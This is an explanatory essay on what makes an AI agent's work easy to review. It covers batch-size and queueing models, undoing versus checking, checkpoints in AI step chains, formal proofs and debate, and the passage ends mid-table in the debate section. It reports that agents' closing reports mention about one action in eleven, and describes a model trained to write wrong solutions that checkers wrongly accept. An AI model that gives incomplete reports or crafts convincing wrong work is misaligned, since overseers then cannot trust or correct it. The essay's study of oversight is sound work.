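# Reviewability: what makes an AI agent's work easy to check, and how to measure it

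## What reviewability means and which properties might produce it

Reviewability is how well, and with how much effort, a reviewer can find what is wrong with a piece of work before relying on it. Programmers use the word for changes to software. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use it in a legal sense, for decision systems whose records allow a court or a regulator to assess them. Reviewability matters more now because of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code repository. An agent can write a thousand lines of code in minutes, but a reviewer, who may be a person or another AI system, still has to decide whether to accept them.

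Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as a single line of text and wants the street, city and postcode in separate database columns. An agent given this job has to add the columns, move existing addresses into them, and change all the code that reads or writes an address.

The agent might return one change of 1,500 lines across 40 files that does all of this and deletes the old column at the end. It might also attach a log of 600 actions and report in a short summary that the migration is complete and the tests pass.

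Or it might follow a pattern known as "expand, migrate, and contract", which Barnett, in *Backward compatible database changes*, a guide from the database company PlanetScale, lays out in six steps:

1. Add the new columns and leave the old one alone.
2. Make the program write every new address to both places.
3. Copy the existing addresses into the new columns.
4. Make the program read from the new columns.
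5. Stop writing to the old column.
6. Delete the old column.

Here the agent submits six small changes, each with a stated purpose, a test and a way back.

If the agent mistakenly defines the postcode column as a number, the Massachusetts postcode 02139 becomes 2139. The mistake is one word among 1,500 lines in the large change, but in the series it is in a change of about ten lines that only defines three columns, so a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing it. The shop's tests may not catch it in either case if they use only Chicago addresses, because postcodes there start with 6.

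### How code review works

A program is a collection of text files, and a team keeps the agreed version of those files in its repository. Someone who wants to change the program works on a separate copy, called a branch, and saves the work in stages, called commits. They then open a pull request, which proposes adding the changes to the agreed version. (Google calls this a CL, and Meta calls it a diff.) According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for a pull request has a description, the commits, the results of automated checks, and a display of the lines added and removed, much like tracked changes in a word processor. The checks include tests, which are small programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. The reviewer comments on particular lines and the author revises, and they repeat this until someone merges the change or rejects it.

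*What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review* (Ram, Sawant and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this informal process, in which the author and reviewer don't have to work at the same time, with the line-by-line group inspections that Fagan formalised in 1976. Reviewers today mostly read the change and not the rest of the program. This saves a lot of time, but they can miss problems elsewhere. If the part of the shop's program that prints invoices still reads the old address column, the pull request doesn't show it, because the agent never changed that file.

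Omissions of this sort are common in agents' work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in open-source software. Of these, 101 failed official tests that the agent could not see, and 76 of the 101 left out something the task required. A small language model reviewed nine attempts with such omissions, seeing only the changed lines, and accepted all nine.

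### Detection rate, false alarm rate and throughput

Reviewability, in measurable terms, is how many of the errors in a piece of work a reviewer can find with a given amount of effort. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags as errors. Guo and colleagues call their versions of these rates "catch" and "over-rejection". They count whole patches (sets of code changes) instead of single errors, so rejecting a defective patch counts as a catch even if the reviewer's reason was wrong.

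Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% stops 8 of the faulty changes but also sends back 9 of the 90 good ones, so more than half of the objections are mistaken. Real figures can be much worse. On a set of 32 patches, Guo and colleagues gave the model GPT-4.1 an organised but unchecked list of possible gaps. It rejected 91% of the defective patches and 86% of the acceptable ones, so it barely distinguished good work from bad.

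Review effort affects throughput, the amount of accepted work that a team completes per unit of time. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but a throughput of zero. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that once agents write the code, the queue for human review limits delivery. It proposes that an independent agent review the code instead, with people stepping in when that agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. This may well raise throughput, but the work still needs to be reviewable, since the reviewers that failed in the experiments of Guo and colleagues were AI models.

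Under this definition, reviewability depends on both the work and what the reviewer has to check it with. A reviewer with a good test can easily check a patch that would be practically impossible to check from the agent's summary alone.

### Four things that are not reviewability

Quality is the property most easily confused with reviewability. Even if the shop's 1,500-line change is flawless, a reviewer would need a day to establish that. The ten-line change with the numeric postcode is wrong, but a reviewer can find that out in a minute. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a correct patch is hard to review without evidence to check, while a failing test that exposes the defect makes a defective patch easy to review.

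Work can also look easy to review without being so. In one of their cases, the task was to make a search filter in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a short, explicit check in the right place and a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. A reviewer who didn't know this would probably approve the patch after reading every line, but would see the fault at once if they tried the filter with a 1.

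Acceptance is also a poor proxy for reviewability. Ram and colleagues, who gave the first empirical definition of reviewability for code changes, found that it was only weakly connected to acceptance. Some accepted work by agents may also never have been reviewed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

Explainability concerns whether a person can understand how a system reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such an explanation helps a decision maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In the paper's maze example, an AI system answers that a route to the exit exists and draws it, so a person can check the answer by tracing the route. If a system labels a hotel review as fake and highlights the words that most influenced the label, the person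 learns something about the system but hardly anything about whether the review is fake. Similarly, the shop's agent could give a full and honest account of why it made postcodes numeric, and the reviewer might find the account reasonable without having verified that the change was correct.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as a requirement that authorized people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) splits it into five conditions, which cover what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the record. A log that notes a database query but omits what the agent asked for and got back fails the first condition. The paper adds that a system can meet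 all five and still take a lot of effort to verify. The shop's log of 600 actions could be complete, tamper-proof and good enough to settle a dispute next year, but of little use to the person who has to approve the change this afternoon.

### Five candidate properties

Five properties of an agent's work might make it more reviewable. Each sounds plausible, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

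*Granularity* is the size of the units into which an agent divides its work or the record of that work. The six database steps are finer-grained than the single change, and a log that lists every command is finer-grained than one that lists only finished subtasks.

*Batch size* is the amount of work an agent submits for one accept-or-reject decision. It can vary separately from granularity, since an agent could divide its work into six tidy commits but submit them all in one pull request. Google's *Small CLs* calls 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, but it also considers how many files the change touches. A 200-line change may be fine in one file but not across 50. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* divides an agent's 1,721-line product-search feature into four layers, each with its own questions for the reviewer, such as whether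 the agent has validated the data in the data layer. GitHub opened its built-in tool for stacked pull requests to the public on 30 July 2026, according to *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026).

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow what the agent did and why. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". But work can be clear without being easy to check, as with the Django patch, which was clear but which a reviewer could not check just by reading it.

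*Reversibility* is how fully and easily someone can undo an action after the agent has taken it. Barnett writes that the six-step pattern permits a return at any step without data loss. This is clearly true of the early steps, but after the fifth, new addresses exist only in the new columns, so going back takes some copying, and after the sixth, it takes a backup. Reversibility limits the harm from a missed error, though undoing a change doesn't itself find errors. It also lets the shop try a change on real customers, watch the results and undo it if necessary, which can reveal faults that reading would not.

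*Ease of verification* is how little effort it takes to check that a result is correct, compared with producing it. With a few lines of code, the shop could rejoin the three new fields for every customer and compare the result with the old line of text. This would flag every lost zero without anyone reading the agent's work. The shop would have to do it before step six, because afterwards the old text is no longer there to compare with.

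### Where the properties conflict

An agent can't simply maximise all five properties. Finer steps make a longer trace (the record of steps, reasons and sources that the reviewer sees), and a longer trace takes more attention to review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw a detailed step-by-step display of what an agent had done on a computer missed small but consequential errors. AI reviewers have trouble with length too. One model that Guo and colleagues tested caught only 17% of omissions when it had the full trace. Cobbe and colleagues warn that, in record-keeping generally, too much information can make a process less transparent.

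A summary is an obvious way to make an agent's work easier to check, but it leaves things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some of this omission is useful, since reviewers don't need to know every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so reviewers can't treat a report that mentions few actions as a warning sign.

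Clear writing can also help a wrong answer pass review. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and another to write incorrect solutions that the checking model would wrongly accept. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the first model's solutions and less accurate at judging the second's.

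Splitting work into small batches also has drawbacks. GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* acknowledges that a reviewer who sees one change apart from the rest of its chain may do a worse job. In the shop, a reviewer who knows databases but not addresses might approve the numeric column in step one, and another might approve the copying script in step three because it correctly puts numbers into a numeric column. Neither would notice that the column should not be numeric. The series also requires six approvals and, for a while, extra code that writes every address twice, which someone has to review and later remove.

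### Beyond code, and the kinds of evidence

None of the definitions depends on software. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records when analysing survey data. This changes which population the results describe, so the choice can be defensible and still need a person's judgement. But software is unusual in giving the reviewer an exact display of what changed, tests that run in seconds, and old versions to return to. A market report or a round of supplier negotiations has little of this, so findings about code are likely to apply best to other work that can acquire similar aids.

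Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the five properties make work easier to check. Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions about batch size or the effort of checking, but its conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Controlled experiments can show cause, because reviewers get the same work in different forms. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2019) compared split and unsplit versions of the same changes and measured defects found, false positives and time. Records of deployed systems show what happens under real workloads but are hard to interpret. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the time to merge a change also reflects reviewers' availability and delays in the process. Surveys show what reviewers believe makes work easy to check, which may differ from what helps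 them find errors. Rules and company reports show what organisations require when mistakes are serious, but only occasionally whether those requirements had any effect.

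## Theory: how much work to submit at once, and when undoing can replace checking

Whether to split the shop's migration into six reviews depends on how much effort it takes to start a review, how long changes wait for a reviewer, and how bad it is to discover a mistake afterwards. Simple models of batch size, waiting and undoing make these dependencies exact. Their numbers are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic, so the models are useful mainly for seeing how the answer changes with each input.

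### The best batch size

Part of the effort of reviewing a change doesn't depend on its size. The reviewer has to open it, read the description, remember how that part of the program works and perhaps start a copy of the shop to try it on. This fixed effort takes F minutes, or F/n minutes per line for a batch of n lines. Reading takes another v minutes per line.

Other costs grow with the batch. Finished lines wait for the rest of the batch before anyone can use them. A reviewer who is tired, or who can't keep 1,000 lines in mind, may also miss a larger share of the errors. Suppose that these costs, converted into minutes of work, come to bn per line, where b is the rate at which they grow with batch size. Then:

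cost per line = F/n + v + bn

Increasing n lowers F/n and raises bn. Their sum is lowest where its derivative, −F/n² + b, equals zero, so the best batch size is √(F/b). This doesn't depend on the reading time v, so a fast reader and a slow one should want batches of the same size if F and b are the same for both.

With F = 12 minutes, v = 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds) and b = 0.0003, the best batch size is √40,000, or 200 lines.

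| Lines per batch | Starting the review (F/n) | Reading (v) | Delay and missed errors (bn) | Total minutes per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.240 | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.435 |
| 100 | 0.120 | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.330 |
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.18 | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| 400 | 0.030 | 0.18 | 0.120 | 0.330 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.300 | 0.492 |

Batches of 50 lines cost 45% more per line than batches of 200, mainly because the reviewer keeps starting again. Batches of 1,000 lines cost 64% more, mainly because of delay and missed errors. The cost stays within 10% of the minimum between 100 and 400 lines, so a team doesn't need precise inputs. If its estimate of b is off by a factor of four, its batch size will be off by a factor of two, and its cost per line will be only 10% above the minimum. The optimum of 200 lines falls between the 100 that Google calls reasonable and the 1,000 that it calls too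 large, but this doesn't support Google's guidance, because other values of F and b would have given a different optimum.

The formula comes from manufacturing. Harris (1913), in *How Many Parts to Make at Once*, considered a factory that has to set up its machines before each production run. Longer runs spread the set-up cost over more parts but tie up more money in stock. According to Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris’s Economical Lot Size Model*, Harris used calculus to minimize the cost per item, and the resulting square-root formula, now called the economic order quantity, became one of the most cited in operations management. Reinertsen (2011), in *Understanding the Magic of Lean Product Development*, draws the same kind of cost curve for product development, with a "transaction cost" that falls as batches grow and a "holding cost" that rises.

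The most useful consequence is that reducing F should make smaller review batches best, just as Erlenkotter notes that methods for reducing set-up costs lead to smaller lots. If a tool starts the copy of the shop automatically and shows the reviewer what changed since their last visit, F might fall from 12 minutes to 3. The best batch would then be 100 lines, and the time per line would fall from 0.30 minutes to 0.24. *The Batch Size Queueing Principle*, a reader's list of Reinertsen's rules on batch size, includes the rule that a lower transaction cost per batch lowers overall costs. A team that imposes small batches without reducing F could easily end up worse off.

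The weakest part of the model is b. Harris could calculate a factory's carrying cost from an interest rate, but b depends partly on errors that nobody found. If reviewers find the same share of errors in long changes as in short ones, b includes only delay, and the best batch could be much larger. The straight line is also a guess. If reviewers cope well up to 400 lines and then start skimming, they will miss many more errors beyond that point, and the formula doesn't account for such a jump. Testing these assumptions requires experiments that vary the batch size.

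The model also treats lines as interchangeable and assumes that splitting work between them does no harm. The numeric postcode is a counterexample, because reviewers who each see only one piece can miss it. Adding a penalty for mistakes that span several pieces would increase the best batch size. Someone checking invoices could use the formula as it stands by counting invoices instead of lines, but it suits a contract less well, since a definition on page 3 can change the meaning of a clause on page 40.

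### Waiting for a reviewer

The batch model puts a price on delay but doesn't predict how long the delay will be. Queueing theory can do this. Let λ be the number of changes that arrive per day and μ the number that the reviewer could handle per day if there were always one waiting. With the figures above, a 200-line change takes 12 minutes to start and 36 to read, so a reviewer with eight hours a day for reviewing has μ = 10. In the simplest model, the average time W from submission to decision is:

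W = 1/(μ − λ)

If 8 changes arrive per day, the average change takes half a day. If 9.84 arrive, it takes 6.25 days. A 23% increase in arrivals makes the average change take 12.5 times as long, although the reviewer can still keep up on average.

This happens because a reviewer can't save idle time for later. If nothing arrives in the morning and a dozen changes arrive in the afternoon, the idle morning doesn't help clear them. A reviewer with a fifth of the day to spare soon catches up, but at 9.84 arrivals a day the reviewer has under eight minutes to spare, and a backlog can last for weeks.

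The formula follows from Little's law, N = λW, which states that the average number of items in a system (N) equals the rate at which they arrive (λ) multiplied by the average time each one spends there (W). This section uses N instead of the usual L because L stands for losses in the undo model below. Suppose that 80 changes arrive over ten days and spend a combined 40 days waiting or under review. Dividing 40 by the 80 changes gives an average of half a day each. Dividing 40 by the ten days gives an average of four changes present at any moment, which equals the arrival rate of 8 per day multiplied by ½ day. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives the physical reason, which is that an item in a queue adds to the count of items and to the total waiting time at once.

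A newly arrived change has N others ahead of it on average. Each of them needs 1/μ days, and so does the new change, so W = (N + 1)/μ. Replacing N with λW and rearranging gives W = 1/(μ − λ). At 9.84 arrivals a day, N is about 61.

Little's law is much more general than the formula for W, because the proof in Little (1961), *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, needed hardly any assumptions about how items arrive, how long they take to serve or in what order. The later paper shows that the law holds exactly over any finite period, even if arrivals rise and fall during the day. A team with an average of 60 open pull requests and 10 new ones a day can therefore work out that each stays open for about six days on average, without timing any of them. But the law relates measurements to each other and doesn't forecast. The team also has to count the right arrivals. Little (1961) points out that arrivals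 that never join the queue must be either left out of λ or included in W with a wait of zero. Pull requests merged without review are an example, and including them lowers the average wait without getting anyone a review sooner.

A team can also use Little's law to limit the average time a change spends in progress, by capping how many changes are in progress at once. Reinertsen shows a task board that allows at most ten items. If eight changes a day pass through such a board, their average time on it can't exceed 10/8 = 1.25 days. This only helps if the agents start less work when the board is full, because otherwise the changes wait somewhere else.

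The formula 1/(μ − λ) needs stronger assumptions. Changes have to arrive at random and independently of each other, and review times have to vary so much that a review already under way will take as long to finish, on average, as a new one takes in total. If every review took exactly 48 minutes, the average time at 9.84 arrivals a day would be about 3.2 days instead of 6.25. Agents may well lengthen the wait, because they can submit changes in bunches, as when twenty of them finish overnight. The formula also gives a long-run average, which the queue takes many months to settle at when it is this close to full capacity. A team could take on a quarter more work, see no trouble for several weeks and wrongly conclude that it had spare capacity.

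More importantly, the formula assumes that reviewers' pace and care stay the same. Someone with 61 changes waiting will probably hurry. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time a proper review takes, must not exceed the time reviewers have. If the work exceeds that time for long, review becomes a formality. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. A short queue therefore doesn't prove that review is working, since reviewers may have shortened it by letting errors through.

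*Queue & AI* (2026) builds this reaction into a queueing model. The modeled reviewer checks an AI draft only if the perceived risk is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful it is to keep other tasks waiting. Spending longer on one draft raises the average human time per task and delays everything else in the queue. An AI system that drafts quickly can therefore slow the whole workflow if its drafts take a long time to check.

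Smaller changes can either shorten the queue or overwhelm the reviewer, depending on F, the time it takes to start each review. Eight changes of 200 lines make 1,600 lines a day. If the agents submit the same lines in changes of 100, each takes 30 minutes to review, and the 16 changes fill the eight-hour day exactly. With no slack, the queue grows without limit. In changes of 1,000 lines, the average wait from submission to decision is 1.1 days, about twice as long as with 200. But if F falls from 12 minutes to 3, changes of 100 lines take 21 minutes each, and the average wait is just over one working hour. This still assumes random arrivals, which is doubtful if an agent submits all the pieces of a task together.

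### When undoing can replace checking

A team can avoid the queue by letting an agent act without review and undoing the errors it finds later. To compare this policy with reviewing first, let p be the probability that an action is wrong and d the probability that a review beforehand catches a wrong action. If a wrong action goes ahead, someone notices in time with probability q and undoes it, with a loss of u. Otherwise the error causes a loss of L. The average loss from an error that gets through is then q·u + (1 − q)·L.

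Acting without review costs p times this amount on average. A review that costs c prevents a share d of it. It is therefore worth reviewing before acting if:

c < d·p·[q·u + (1 − q)·L]

Suppose an agent's action has a 5% chance of being wrong, a review would catch 60% of errors, and an uncorrected error costs $10,000. If nobody can undo the action, a review is worth 0.6 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $300. If undoing it costs $100 and someone notices 90% of errors in time, the average error costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,090, and a review is worth only about $33. A $50 review therefore pays for itself if the action is permanent but not if it can be undone.

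The value of being able to undo an error depends mostly on whether someone notices it in time. Of the $33, $30 comes from the 10% of errors that nobody notices in time, so making the undo free would lower the value of a review only to $30. If people noticed 99% of errors instead of 90%, the value would fall from $33 to about $6. If nobody ever noticed, a review would be worth the full $300, even if undoing worked perfectly.

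The shop can easily correct the numeric postcode column as long as the old address column exists. But if it has few customers in Massachusetts, months might pass before a parcel goes astray, and by then the old column may be gone. The shop can take two steps that raise q without making the undo itself any easier. It can compare the new fields with the old text the day after the migration, and it can wait a month before deleting the old column, which gives people longer to notice errors.

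The cost u varies a lot between actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that have to change course in the middle of a task, divides actions into four classes:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading the address table, need no undoing.
- Actions with an exact inverse, such as adding an empty column, usually cost little to undo.
- Actions that someone can only compensate for always cost something. If the shop has posted a parcel to the wrong address, it can send another, but it pays for both.
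- Actions without any remedy, such as sending customers' addresses to a stranger, leave a permanent effect.

The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation once the agent has acted. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives a way to count the actions that a reviewer might want to see beforehand. If 2% of an agent's 600 actions have an unavoidable undo cost, the reviewer might want to see those 12 beforehand rather than all 600.

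An undo command doesn't by itself make an action easy to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists what a credible claim of reversibility needs: the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a recovery path that someone has verified, protection for later work, and a boundary that keeps out irreversible effects on the outside world. The need to protect later work is easy to overlook. Restoring yesterday's copy of the shop's database would bring back the correct postcodes but erase today's orders. So u rises with every hour that the error goes unnoticed, although it is fixed in the formula.

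The model gives a reason to concentrate review on particular actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes checkpoints before consequential and hard-to-reverse changes, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated the task. In the model, these correspond to a high L or u, a high p, and an L that includes other people's losses. According to the paper, a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late. A later check can still help with reversible actions because it raises q.

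The formula assumes that the errors a reviewer would catch are no easier to notice afterwards than the ones the reviewer would miss, which is often doubtful. If review catches only errors that customers would have reported anyway, it saves just the $100 cost of undoing each one, and in the example it is worth $3. If it catches all the errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, along with some of the others, it is worth about $52. A reviewer with a modest detection rate can therefore be valuable if they look for errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as wrong data that causes no visible failure.

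The formula also omits the cost of reviewers sometimes blocking correct actions, which belongs in c. Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could ruin the company, so it may then be sensible to pay for reviews that the formula doesn't justify.

The model applies equally to payments, orders and emails, but in software, old versions keep u low, and tests and monitoring keep q high. A misleading market report is easy to withdraw, but the company may already have acted on it and may never learn that the report was wrong.

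### Where to check a run of AI steps

An agent's task usually has many steps, and someone has to decide which ones to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an economic problem. It models a firm's work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, an AI system can do it and a person can check the result, or the AI system can pass its result straight to the next AI step. A run of AI steps with one check at the end is a "chain".

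Let t be the time a person needs to instruct the AI system and evaluate one attempt at the chain, and let s be the probability that the system gets a given step right (q in the paper). Failures are independent, and if the final result is wrong, the whole chain runs again. A chain of k equally difficult steps succeeds with probability s^k, so it takes an average of 1/s^k attempts and t/s^k of human time.

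The key assumption is that t depends only on the last step. In the paper's example, a data scientist checks a report, which takes the same effort whether the AI system only drafted the report or also fetched the data and ran the analysis. Adding a step to the chain therefore lowers the chance of success but requires no more checking. It can make sense to give the AI system a step that a person would do better, because doing that step by hand would break the chain and add another check.

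This favours checking many steps at once. Dividing t/s^k by k gives the human time per step, which is lowest when k = −1/ln s, or roughly one divided by the failure rate. If the AI system gets 90% of steps right, the best chain has nine or ten steps and takes 0.29t per step, compared with 1.11t for checking each step separately. At 99%, the best chain has about 100 steps. As agents become more reliable, then, checking larger and larger pieces takes the least human time per step.

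The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person 5 units of time by hand, and one AI attempt takes 1 unit to manage. The AI system always succeeds at five easy steps but succeeds at the five hard ones only 10% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the person does the hard ones by hand and checks each easy one, which takes 30 units in total. If the easy steps come first, the AI system can do all five in one chain that the person checks once, and the total falls to 26. Demirer and colleagues define a "fragmentation index" that measures how scattered the AI-friendly steps are. They prove that when every AI attempt takes the same time to manage, the index stays between one eighth and five quarters of the lowest achievable time. An agent's designer could group routine steps together so that one check covers them all.

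Small improvements in AI can also remove checks abruptly. In one example, a short step that needs a skilled worker precedes a long, simple one. As the AI's quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, the cost falls slowly from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the cheapest option is to chain both steps and have a less skilled worker check only the final result, and the cost falls quickly towards 2.

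But at a quality of 0.77, the chain succeeds on only 16% of attempts. The policy is efficient because the worker recognises every failure and tries again. If the worker missed one failure in ten, about a third of the results they accepted would be wrong. The model does not include missed failures, so its case for long chains holds only where the final check is very reliable.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined a US government list of about 18,000 work tasks in 872 occupations with records of which tasks people had used the AI system Claude for. The list doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they had the language model GPT-5-mini arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other, in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, clearly longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings. Occupations whose AI-suitable tasks were more scattered also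 used AI for fewer of them, but this result was statistically significant only under the broader of two definitions of suitability. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the one immediately before or after it did. The difference fell to 4 or 5 points when they compared tasks of the same detailed type.

These patterns fit the model, but the paper doesn't claim they are causal, and the average run is only 1.45 tasks, which is barely a chain. The larger gap for reviewability is that the data record what people used Claude for but not whether they checked the result of one task before starting the next. The data support the idea that people give neighbouring tasks to AI together, but they don't test the assumption that one check at the end takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one.

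There is some evidence against that assumption. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents and found a common pattern in how they dealt with mistakes. The user looks at the result and, if it seems wrong, goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. The user then tells the agent how to fix it and waits while the agent redoes the rest. In the paper's model, each of these stages takes time. An early check adds a little time but shortens the search and the redoing if something has gone wrong. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time.

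They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. With the model's checkpoints, a task took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds it took when people checked only at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because people only had to consider the most recent steps. So checks took more effort when they covered more work, which the batch model assumes but the chain model does not.

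Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task, but added 4.5% when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing. Under the model's settings, agents had an 87.5% to 93% chance of success at each step, so only about a third of runs would finish without an error. A more reliable agent would need fewer checkpoints.

This experiment measured time, not detection rate. The model assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will recognise it as wrong, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants, people failed to identify an error. In three of these, all in the cooking game, they saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the step that caused it. The other two were hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as an error. For example, the agent sometimes picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport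 links.

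## Theory: when checking is easier than doing

The chain model of Demirer and colleagues assumes that checking a final result takes the same effort however much work went into it. This is nearly true for some kinds of output, such as a solved Sudoku. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Reveal the Power of ‘Quantum Proofs’* explains that computer scientists would call the filled grid a "proof", meaning a certificate that confirms the answer. A hard puzzle can take an hour to solve but a few minutes to check, because the checker only has to confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, regardless of who solved the puzzle or how.

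Factoring a number works the same way. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions to reach 83, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For a number with two more digits, this kind of search takes roughly ten times as long, while the multiplication takes hardly any longer.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, in which case some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

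NP guarantees short, easily checked proofs only for "yes" answers. A correctly filled grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but for large puzzles nobody knows a similarly short way to prove that there is none. Code review has the same asymmetry. One input that makes a program fail proves that it has a bug, but no single input proves that it has none, so a reviewer learns more from a failing test than from a passing one.

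These definitions describe how effort grows as problems get larger, so they don't guarantee that a particular reviewer will find checking easier than doing the work. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which language models were better at producing answers than at verifying them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), by contrast, three models checked their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and each classified a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is weak evidence that checking is easier, because a model could match the share it had written correctly by approving every step. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI checkers catch a smaller share of wrong answers when a more capable model wrote them. Ordinary checking may therefore get harder as agents improve, unless their answers come with something better to check.

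### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually check proofs by reading them. In 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

A proof in the programming language Lean spells out every step, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so a reviewer has to trust the checker but not the proof's author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

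In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents produced 13 million lines in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person. At the batch model's reading speed of 0.18 minutes a line, a reviewer would need almost 20 working years to read them. Not counting boilerplate, about 7% of the lines came from early attempts in which the agents had lost track of the project. The length and untidiness would make the proof harder for a person to read, but they don't make Lean's check less reliable. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own Lean proof, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post of 4 September, and identified the 1995 account of Wiles's argument that Claude had followed.

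Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people meant, so it would also accept a proof of a slightly different statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this was easy to check because a program could compare Claude's statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, and the two matched. The proof also relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author who can add axioms can prove anything.

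Most work has no reference copy to compare with. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company formalized the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. A mistake in the "trusted base", the part that Lean takes as given, weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version, though the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool to audit the work.

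The online shop's agent could prove that every new postcode field contains a whole number from 0 to 99,999. The proof would be valid even though the agent had changed 02139 to 2139. A better specification is that joining the new fields gives back the old address for every customer. A reviewer can judge this specification in a minute, but someone has to think of it first.

### Debate

Many questions have no certificate short enough for a person to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to judge answers to some of them:

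1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which they can attack each other's claims.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and both train to win.

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are seven primes below 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) The judge doesn't want to test every number, so Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong too. The other system, Bob, points to a wrong part, and Alice has to split it again.

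| Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 3 from 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 2 from 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 from 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 is prime |

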